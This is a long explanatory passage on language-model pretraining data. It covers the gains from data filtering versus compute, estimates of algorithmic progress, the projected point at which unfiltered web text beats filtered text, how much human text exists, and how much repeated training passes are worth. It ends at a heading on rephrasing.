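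Two of the older entries did worse than their predecessors. GPT-NeoX, the successor to the 2020 recipe, fell behind GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers suspect noise in the tests, because GPT-NeoX was ahead on smaller budgets and predicted FineWeb-Edu text better. The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText. Its 22 sources include patents, legal opinions and computer code, which help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The researchers had to extrapolate curves to get multipliers for both entries.

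The researchers name several reasons not to read 12.0 against 3.7 as a general verdict on data and models:

- Many changes to model design exist to make large runs possible at all. They stop training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and this is worth little in a small run that was never going to fail.
- A small model has little room, so it gains a lot from careful selection. A large one may be able to absorb nearly everything.
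- Other tests, such as coding, would reward different data.
- They tuned only one setting carefully, the peak learning rate, so the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars.
- They did not test text from new sources, text written by paid experts or synthetic text. Most of the corpora are selections from the same Common Crawl, and a developer can only improve a fixed stock so far by selecting from it.

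Scale is the most serious of these limits. By Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText is larger than that, so the models probably never ran short of text. The experiment therefore measures the value of data selection when good text is plentiful and compute is scarce. The largest developers may instead have plenty of compute and too little good text.

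There is some evidence that selection still saves computing power in much larger training runs. DCLM's longer run, which nearly matched Llama 3 8B on MMLU, took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 7.2 × 10²³ for Meta's model. That suggests selection can cut the computing power needed by a factor of up to six or seven at ten thousand times the experiment's scale. The comparison somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because Meta trained its model far past the point where extra text adds much, and on a wider range of material than MMLU covers.

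### Why published estimates differ so much

Most estimates of progress come from published models rather than new experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 64 times. It compared the performance of models of different ages with the compute and text used to train them, and attributed the unexplained improvement to better methods. It assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is false. A critic has argued that correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower.

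In a 2026 post in Epoch AI's newsletter, the lead researcher on that estimate moved to a personal best guess of a roughly tenfold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times, after counting all stages of training. The researcher calls the evidence shoddy and questions whether model designs have changed enough to explain such a rate. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times more efficient, yet their algorithms do not look that different. The researcher concludes that better data and innovations that matter more at larger scale probably both help explain this.

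Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from a figure of 22,000-fold for total efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023, then removed individual innovations from small models to measure how much extra compute each model needed. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made small models 7.9 times more efficient, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. The September experiment found the same shortfall.

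They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older network design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, the gain from switching to early transformers is 352-fold. Moving from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else they included multiplies it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

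This is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. But on this argument, a yearly rate of progress depends on which model is used for comparison. If a developer adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips, its models' measured advantage over LSTMs would keep growing, but they would show no progress against ordinary transformers of the same size. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token appear to improve by 63% a year against LSTMs as computing budgets grow, while their advantage over standard transformers stays at a factor of two.

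The two results are compatible, although this one seems to contradict the claim that data drives progress. The September experiment began in 2019, after the switch to transformers, and used the best model size for every recipe, which removes the benefit of Chinchilla's correction. Without those two innovations, Gundlach and colleagues' total shrinks to the factor of 2.6, not far from the 3.7 that the September experiment found for recipes. Both results suggest that ordinary improvements to the transformer have reduced the compute needed by a factor of a few, rather than thousands.

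They do disagree about data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets and left data out of their total. They judge from DCLM's comparisons at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP that most older web corpora differ in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although DCLM's developers claimed a factor of ten for their own corpus. In the latest version of their paper, they acknowledge that newer corpora such as UltraFineWeb could have a larger effect, and they cite the September experiment. Their total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, and better data could explain some of that gap.

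An AI researcher makes the boldest case for data, arguing from experience of the field that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. The main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that has nearly the same design as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. The researcher's essay proposed much the same test that the September experiment later carried out, and predicted that the datasets would matter more. However, the "data" in this argument includes synthetic exercises and questions written by paid experts, chosen to match the tasks that developers measure, so an experiment on selecting web pages cannot test most of the argument. The argument may also overstate general progress, since a model trained on the tested skills can improve at those and get worse at others.

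*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* breaks down one fall in training costs by cause. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and a small open project called nanochat later matched its score on DCLM's CORE tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for more efficient use of the chips and 8 for better data. These are guesses by a writer who admits to having no experience of training language models, but the guess of 8 came seven months before the September experiment measured 12.0 for a similar change of corpus.

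| Estimate | Period | Measured by | Total gain | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2012–2023 | Performance of published models | 22,000 times | Not separated |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss of small models, extrapolated | 3,360 times | Left out; up to 3 times in earlier work |
| September 2026 experiment | 2019–2025 | Ten easy tests, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | About 15 times | 12.0 times by itself |
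| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2019 to nanochat | CORE tests | About 100 times without hardware | About 8 times (a guess) |

Better web text seems to have cut the compute that small models need to reach a given score on standard tests by a factor of about ten since 2019. This is a large saving, roughly equal to what a frontier developer gains from a year and a half of growth in its compute budget. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models grows fivefold each year.

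### When unfiltered text wins

All these figures are based on the assumption that text is plentiful. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked what happens when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. The title refers to a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods built on human judgment tend to work better at first, but later fall behind simpler methods that make better use of growing compute. Mohri and colleagues suspected that the same would happen to filters.

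The three Stanford researchers define the value of a dataset D as the lowest loss that any model can reach with it, at any cost:

L*(D) = the minimum, over model size M and training length N, of the loss after training on D

They didn't have the resources to train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's unfiltered pool and made five filtered versions of it.

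| Filter | Pages it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Those with at least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Those without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Those a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass the rules above and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
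| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb's, after removing duplicates and low scorers | 2.1% | 14 million |

They then trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for longer and longer, repeating the text many times where necessary. They measured the average loss on three kinds of fairly clean text, none of which favours models trained on junk: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks and articles.

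The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on text from the four looser filters than on raw text. After 100 billion training tokens, about 150 passes through the whole raw sample, the version trained on raw text was still behind and showed no sign of catching up. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on raw text than on any of the five filtered versions, and raw text pulled ahead sooner in larger models. As compute increased, raw text went from the worst choice to the best, and the 1-billion-parameter model trained on it had the lowest loss of all, 3.37.

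More than two thirds of the sample failed the English filter, and the test text was all in English. Even so, training on the rejected pages apparently helped the larger models predict good English, though most of those pages must be in other languages or barely readable.

The DCLM version's 14 million tokens might have been too few for a fair test, so Mohri and colleagues also gave that filter 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. Raw text still won with a large enough model and enough training. Three simple question-answering tests showed roughly the same trend, though with a lot of noise. The experiment doesn't reveal much about the skills that distinguish frontier models, because all of these models are weak. A loss of 3.37 corresponds to choosing among about 29 equally likely tokens.

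### Random and shuffled words

To test how much junk a model can tolerate, the researchers added artificial junk to the sample. One version consisted of documents made from 10,000 invented words, each a random string of three to eight letters. Another consisted of more pages from Common Crawl, with the words on each page shuffled. At the extreme, they added eight times as much shuffled text as real text, so only about a tenth of the corpus was intact.

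Both kinds of junk harmed the 15-million-parameter model, whatever the amount. As models grew, the damage from random words shrank towards zero, and a small amount (20%) even helped slightly. The researchers aren't sure why. The random words may have discouraged the model from memorising, or, separated by spaces, they may have resembled real text a little.

Shuffled text was clearly useful to larger models. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion training tokens, every corpus with shuffled pages beat the plain sample except the one with eight times as much shuffled text. The model trained on that corpus had not caught up after 100 billion tokens, though its loss was still falling. A shuffled page keeps the same words, so a model can still learn that "France", "Paris" and "capital" are related if they appear together, even without the original sentence.

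Mohri and colleagues found that shuffling did lasting harm in one place, the first word of a document. At that point a model has no evidence of whether the text will be in order, so its prediction has to allow for both kinds of text. With twice as much shuffled text as real text, the 330-million-parameter model was better on average over a whole document but lost that advantage on the first token. A few tokens later, it could distinguish the two kinds. This hardly matters in practice, because most uses of a language model involve much longer passages, but it suggests that junk is harmless mainly when the model can distinguish it from real text.

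Text that looks good but is false is a different problem. A model trained on many pages that give Copenhagen as the capital of France will learn that error. To measure how common such pages are, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages matching MMLU questions and had a language model judge them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In astronomy the figures were 2.03 and 0.14, and in world religions 5.89 and zero.

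They also derived a condition for when a filter helps with a question. Suppose a model's answer reflects the share p of relevant training pages that give the right answer, and let r be the rate at which the filter keeps wrong pages divided by the rate at which it keeps right ones. Filtering then lowers the loss on that question by

−ln(p + (1 − p)r)

This is positive only if r is below 1, which means the filter must remove a larger share of wrong pages than of right ones. In medical genetics, p is about 0.92 by the counts above, so a perfect filter, with r = 0, would lower the loss by only 0.08. A filter that kept wrong pages at twice the rate of right ones would raise it by about the same amount. Quality classifiers don't check facts, so there is no strong reason to expect them to have a low r. The counts come from a brief search for questions with rare, easily matched words, and p is probably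 lower for subjects with many popular misconceptions.

### Why a larger model can afford junk

Mohri and colleagues explain the role of size with a simple network that has one hidden layer and only adds and multiplies. Its capacity is its rank, the number of separate patterns it can pass from input to output. The training data come from several tasks with non-overlapping inputs, and each task requires one such pattern.

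If the rank is at least as large as the number of tasks, every task gets its own channel. The network handles all of them as well as the noise in the data permits, and learning the junk doesn't make the network worse at the useful tasks. With a lower rank, the network has to leave something out. It keeps the patterns that reduce the average error most, which tend to be the most common ones.

Suppose nine tenths of the text is spam, one tenth is chemistry, and the two are unrelated and equally hard to learn. A network with a single channel will learn only the spam, since that gives the lowest average error. If the developer removes the spam, the same network learns chemistry. A network with two channels learns both without filtering.

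This matches the experiments, in which junk hurt small models but not large ones. It explains why junk stops hurting, but not why shuffled pages helped, which requires some overlap between what models learn from junk and what the tests measure. The simplified model is an after-the-fact explanation, and real transformers are far more complicated.

### The projected crossover at 10³⁰ FLOP

To find out whether this matters for the full web, the team repeated the comparison between raw text and RefinedWeb-filtered text with larger samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each model and sample, they looked for the crossover, the smallest amount of training at which raw text beats the best result the same model can get from the filtered version.

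The amount of training needed to reach the crossover, the point at which raw text gave better results, grew faster than the sample. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. The largest sample held 15 times as much text as the smallest but required about 150 times as much training. At 80 million parameters, there was no crossover for the largest sample. Larger models needed far fewer passes, so a developer who wants to benefit from more raw text has to enlarge the model too.

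The researchers extended this trend to DCLM's whole pool of 240 trillion tokens in two ways. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio in DeepSeek-V4. The other assumes four passes through the pool, a common estimate of how often a model can repeat text before the benefit fades. The crossover is near 10³⁰ FLOP in both cases.

The two methods agree on the budget but imply very different models. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the ratio of 600 gives a model of about 17 trillion parameters that goes through the pool about 42 times. Four passes give a model of about 170 trillion parameters, over a hundred times the total size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agreement on the budget supports the fit more than the forecast, because the pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in the experiments. Some of the crossovers behind the fit were also extrapolated from runs that stopped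 too early.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the largest training run with a public estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data. The projected crossover is roughly 1,060 times higher. If compute budgets keep growing fivefold a year, the largest run would reach it around the start of 2031. With fourfold or sixfold growth, Epoch AI's lower and upper limits, it would do so in late 2031 or mid-2030, respectively.

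The starting point is uncertain. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the estimates, which include post-training, can be wrong by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction, depending on how good the evidence is. About half of the notable models have no estimate, and many of those are the newest leading ones, so a larger run may already have happened. A tenfold error would move the date by about a year and a half, which matters less than the uncertainty in the crossover itself.

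### When to filter and when to keep everything

The choice depends on how much text a budget requires compared with how much the filter would leave. The table shows both amounts for three budgets at 600 tokens per parameter. The calculations use 3.8 trillion tokens for DCLM-Baseline and 31 trillion for RefinedWeb's rules, assuming those rules keep 13% of DCLM's pool.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens required | Passes through DCLM-Baseline | Passes through RefinedWeb-style text | Passes through the raw pool |
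|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 3.2 trillion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ (GPT-6 Astra) | 307 trillion | 81 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 10³⁰ | 10,000 trillion | 2,600 | 320 | 42 |

A developer with 10²³ FLOP can't train on the whole strictly filtered corpus even once. Strict filtering is clearly right in this case, because any low-quality text would replace better text. Nearly all academic groups and most companies are in this position, where the multiplier of around ten applies.

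The strict corpus is much too small for the compute budget of the largest current run. Even at Chinchilla's ratio, which requires far less text, a model would go through it about 15 times. At this scale, it makes more sense to use a looser filter or to recover more good pages, for example by pooling the output of several extraction tools. Removing everything that RefinedWeb's rules reject still seems worthwhile, since those rules are projected to keep helping until the budget is a thousand times larger. Frontier developers also have books, code, licensed text and synthetic data, which raise the budget at which raw web pages become worth including.

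The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also leave out much of what frontier developers do:

- The models are dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. Many current models, including DeepSeek-V4, do not, and they may be more sensitive to bad text.
- There was no post-training, so nobody knows whether a model raised on raw pages makes an equally good assistant.
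- The pool dates from before 2023 and contains little text written by AI. Newer crawls contain more, and it could be more harmful than random words, because it looks like good text.
- Small samples contain few duplicates, while the full web contains a great many.
- The models saw all their text in random order and with equal weight. Developers who save their best text for the end may get some of the benefit of both.

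The last of these makes the choice between filtering and keeping everything less strict, because a quality score can also decide how often and how late a page appears in training. Mohri and colleagues show that most rejected pages have some value to a large enough model, and the September experiment shows that a small model's limited training should go to better pages. For the argument that data decides the race, this means skill at filtering most helps developers with little compute, while those with the most compute increasingly need more text.

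## How much good text there is and how far repetition stretches it

Developers with the largest compute budgets can already train on more text than remains after strict filtering. How much this limits them depends on how much usable text exists and how many times a model can train on the same text and still learn something.

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They were 80% confident that developers would start using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

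### How Epoch AI reached 300 trillion tokens

The calculation starts from Google's search index, which the researchers took as a measure of the public web and put at about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the indexed web holds roughly

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues used a range for each of these numbers, which gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of the spread comes from the page count, since the index could hold from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages.

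They then adjusted the stock for quality and repetition. Earlier filtering experiments suggest that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. Repeating text during training increases the effective stock, so they multiplied it by three to five. The middle of these ranges (about 20% and 3.9) turns 510 trillion into roughly 400 trillion, which is close to the published figure given the uncertainty of the estimate.

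The 300 trillion therefore counts the same text several times. Dividing it by three to five gives 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens. The Educating Silicon blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) gives a similar, separate estimate of 60 to 160 trillion tokens for all high-quality web text, with a question mark after the numbers.

The correction for quality looks like the weakest step. DCLM kept 1.6% of its pool, and the same share of the indexed web would be 8 trillion tokens. RefinedWeb's rules, which keep about 13%, would leave 66 trillion. Both shares are a little low for this purpose because the raw pool contains duplicates, but the choice of filter still changes the estimate about eightfold.

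Estimates of the supply of good text depend heavily on which sources count as good and how often models can reuse them. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. It put the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that only about half of good text came from the web and the rest from books, papers and similar sources. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text can do better than those sources, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models can train on the same text several times, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

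### Checking the forecast against real training sets

To predict when developers would use the whole stock, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections of demand. One continues the historical trend, in which the largest training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, from a starting point of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from the projected compute C of the largest training run and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, which gives

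D = √(20C / 6)

Demand for text reaches the supply at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, most likely in 2028. Many developers train on more tokens per parameter than this estimate assumes. Using five times as many brings the date forward to 2027, and using a hundred times as many brings it forward to 2025.

Several developers have since disclosed the size of their training sets. Most of the figures below come from *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (Tramel, 2026), a list of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The figure for Microsoft's model comes from *MAI-Thinking-1*, finisky's summary of the model's technical report.

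| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | about 40 trillion | 13% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion | 10% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 10% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | 2026 | 30 trillion | 10% |
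| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |

On the historical trend, the largest training set would have held about 24 trillion tokens in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Meta's set was well above that trend in April 2025, but no later set in the table is larger. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 used more than 36 trillion tokens, but gives no exact figure. The disclosed sets have therefore roughly stopped growing, which might be a sign that good text is scarce, but developers may equally have run short of chips or moved compute to post-training.

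The totals also overstate how much human text these models used. The last 15 trillion tokens for Kimi K2.5 mix text with images. Arcee, an American company, trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, and AI models wrote more than 8 trillion tokens of its training dataset.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these figures for their frontier models, so outsiders have to estimate them from compute. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would correspond to about 56 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio, almost exactly on trend. At 600 tokens per parameter, it would correspond to 307 trillion, about as much as Epoch AI's estimate of the entire stock of text. Both numbers are too high to the extent that the compute went into post-training. The forecast date could still be some way off or could already have arrived, depending on how OpenAI trained the model.

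### What another pass is worth

Epoch AI's allowance for repetition relies on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023). They trained about 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, going through some datasets as many as 1,500 times. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that made one pass through 178 billion.

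The researchers summarise their results with a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R*, fitted at about 15, sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The table shows the formula's results for 10 trillion unique tokens.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Value of the last pass, compared with fresh text |
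|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37.2 trillion | 85% |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 104.8 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 148.9 trillion | 8% |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training once on four times as much text. Forty passes use ten times as much compute as four but give only four times the benefit, and no number of passes can give more benefit than 160 trillion fresh tokens.

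Even this is too generous, because under the formula an extra pass can never raise the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise partway through some of their runs, including one with 44 passes, and say their formula doesn't account for this.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the effect more directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes and compared them with models of the same size trained once on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. After that, the value fell faster than the older formula predicts. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after about four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models trained on 300. The older formula puts this point at about 25 passes. About a quarter of the repeated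 runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass through the same text.

For a model with N parameters that makes P passes through U unique tokens, they found that the extra loss compared with fresh text is about

0.02 × z^1.07, where z = (P − 1)N / U

For a model with 300 million parameters trained on 3 billion unique tokens, the loss penalty for repeating data is about 0.006 bits per byte of text at four passes and about 0.03 at sixteen. The penalty grows with model size, so a larger model should make fewer passes over the same corpus. On a corpus of 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The public web is close to a fixed corpus, so frontier developers should expect little benefit from forty passes. Epoch AI's factor of three to five looks about right.

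The order of the text also matters. Repeating one portion many times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. This effect was far larger than most of the others in the study.

### Getting more from the same text

Chai and Xiong used a single training recipe. With half a billion tokens, its predicted loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and about five passes over the data. Using more compute than that made the model worse. Other researchers have raised this limit by changing the recipe.

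Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With the usual settings, their models began to memorise the text, and both extra passes and extra parameters eventually raised the loss. To counter this, they used much stronger weight decay, a form of regularization that discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with this stronger weight decay the loss kept falling as models grew from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Extending the curve to an infinitely large model gives a loss of 3.43.

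Kim and colleagues trained several models with 300 million parameters from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Three of these models together beat the 3.43 projected for a single infinitely large model, probably because each one picks up somewhat different patterns from the same text.

They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match both methods combined. Running eight models for every request would take a lot of computation, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate the ensemble's predictions kept 83% of the benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens outperformed ordinary training on 73 billion, which they report as a 17.5-fold reduction in the text needed.

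The factor of 5.17 compares two projected limits at infinite compute, so no real training run has achieved it. The researchers found similar gains with somewhat larger datasets, but 200 million tokens is far fewer than the trillions in a frontier corpus. If the whole gain carried over to that scale, it would delay the exhaustion of public text by about two years at the historical rate of growth in demand.

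Two studies from June 2026 tried hiding or altering parts of the text so that each repetition differs. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model on each passage both as written and with random tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, for models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens. The method requires extra computation at every step.

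In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on only 75 million tokens. With plain repetition, the loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at the 16th pass, then rose for the rest of the run. Replacing a few tokens with random ones, reversing some passages and sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead lowered the minimum loss to 3.805. That is like choosing among 45 equally likely tokens instead of 55. But the team used weaker weight decay than is standard, so some of this gain may be the same one that Kim and colleagues had already found.

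Repeating real text also compares well with training on artificial patterns first. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested models that spent up to a tenth of a fixed compute budget on material such as strings of nested brackets before moving to 100 million tokens of real text. All of them ended with a higher loss than a model that spent the whole budget on repeated passes over the real text.

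### Scarcity outside English

Experiments on 100 million tokens are relevant in practice because, as Muennighoff and colleagues point out, that is about how much filtered web text exists for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. A single pass through that much text justifies a model of only about 7 million parameters. The researchers made both the model and the number of passes 20 to 60 times larger, which cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times the compute.

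The web has hundreds of billions of tokens of German text, compared with many trillions in English. Developers of German models have to decide whether to use nearly all of it once or select the best and repeat it. Aynetdinov and colleagues tested this on about 500 million German web documents. They kept the 5% that classifiers rated coherent, informative and educational, which came to 28 billion tokens, and compared this subset with a random sample of the whole collection.

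| Model size | Training text | Passes | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 100 billion random tokens | 1 | 34.4 |
| 350 million | 28 billion selected tokens | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| 350 million | 28 billion selected tokens | 7.2 | 40.2 |
| 1 billion | 28 billion selected tokens | 7.2 | 44.1 |

The random sample gave worse results than the selected text even when the researchers extended it to 200 billion tokens, all of them new to the model. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the selected text was ahead by 5.1 points after 100 billion training tokens, slightly more than for the smaller model. The advantage remained after the team trained the models to follow instructions. The small model trained on 7.2 passes over the selected text then answered 19.7% of questions correctly, compared with 11.2% for the one trained on 200 billion random tokens.

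Repetition helped only when the filter was good. Another group's selection of 21 billion tokens, repeated 4.8 times, scored 33.1, below the random sample. Aynetdinov and colleagues blame the weaker models that group used to judge the pages.

These results fit Chai and Xiong's formula, which predicts that seven passes through 28 billion tokens should raise the loss of a model this size by about 0.001 bits per byte, too little to show up in these results. Repetition would probably harm a much larger German model more, because it would have far less text per parameter. The tests also favour the selected text to some extent, since several of them resemble school exams and one of the filters selects educational pages. Still, for a small model in a language like German, strict filtering and several passes seem clearly better than training once on all the text.

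A larger model needs text from other languages. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model whose first corpus combined Japanese with English, Chinese, Korean and computer code, with a target of about 20 trillion tokens.

### How fast new text appears

People add usable text to the web slowly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated growth of 0% to 10% a year, after finding that Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade and the number of internet users was growing by only 2% to 4% a year. New pages seem to do little more than replace those that disappear. Kim and colleagues use 3%. At that rate, a stock of 510 trillion tokens, of which perhaps a fifth are usable, gains about 3 trillion good tokens a year, a tenth of what DeepSeek needed for one model.

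Paying people to write more would not increase the supply of good text much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

AI models write far faster, with OpenAI's reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Most of this text stays in private conversations, but some ends up on public pages, which enlarges the web without adding to the human text that Epoch AI's estimate covers. Developers have reason to remove it from training data, since repeated training on model output can make a model's writing increasingly uniform. Growth in the number of pages is therefore becoming a poor guide to growth in useful text.

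Chatbots may also reduce the supply of new human writing. A programmer who asks a chatbot about an error has no need to post the question on Stack Overflow, so nobody writes a public answer that a later model could learn from. The exchange stays in the chatbot company's records instead. Losing these posts would barely change total page counts, but it matters because people use such sites to write down solutions to new problems.

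### Is text running out?

Elon Musk has said that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes both remarks and disputes them. Whether Musk and Sutskever are right depends on which text they mean.

AI developers are running out of the best English web pages. DCLM's strict filter leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, and a model trained on 33 trillion would have to go through them almost nine times. It is premature to say the same of usable public text in general, at least for developers that disclose their figures. Even if DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set contained only web text and no repeats, it would amount to between a third and a half of the 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens in Epoch AI's estimate. Some of the rest is out of reach because websites block the crawlers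 that collect it.

Private text is far from exhausted. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. They doubt that developers will use it at scale, because doing so would violate users' privacy, much of the text is probably worse than ordinary web text, and it belongs to competing companies.

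The AI researcher Nathan Lambert draws a different conclusion from the same division in Interconnects' *We aren’t running out of training data*, arguing that only open data is running out. The largest companies can license text, pay people to write it or generate it themselves, while smaller developers depend on what anyone may download. He seems right about who feels a shortage first, although licensed platforms add less text than their fame suggests. Reddit made up 3.4% of one large open corpus, and Lambert expects new posts to take years to match the archive that was already public.

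Additional text also becomes less useful long before the supply runs out. In the Chinchilla scaling law, the part of the loss caused by limited text is 411/D^0.28, where D is the number of training tokens. This is 0.064 at 40 trillion tokens, 0.036 at 300 trillion and 0.019 at 3,000 trillion. Going from 40 trillion tokens to Epoch AI's estimated stock of 300 trillion would lower the loss by about 0.03, and a further tenfold increase would lower it by less than 0.02. Gains of this size can still matter, since the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was only 0.05. However, the figure for 3,000 trillion tokens extrapolates the formula to more than 2,000 times the amount of text Chinchilla was trained on.

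Models can keep improving after the stock of text is fully used, because developers can keep enlarging them while training on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in compute normally does, before the gains level off. Compute is currently growing fivefold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes just under three years, but achieving the same improvement with a fixed corpus would take more compute and therefore longer.

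## What can replace human web text

Demand for training data is growing much faster than the supply of new human-written text, so developers are looking for substitutes. They have models rewrite existing pages, train models on tasks that a program can grade, license private archives and pay experts to write. Some of these methods add information that the web lacks, while others only make existing information easier to learn.

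For rewritten text, there is a mathematical limit. Let W stand for the facts about the world, X for the original text, M for the model that rewrites it and Y for the result. Y depends on W only through X and M, so

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X, M)

where I(A; B) is the amount of information that B carries about A. A rewritten page can't contain more about the world than the original page and the rewriting model contain between them. It may still be better training data, because a model learns only part of what a text contains.

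### Rephrasing in Kimi K2

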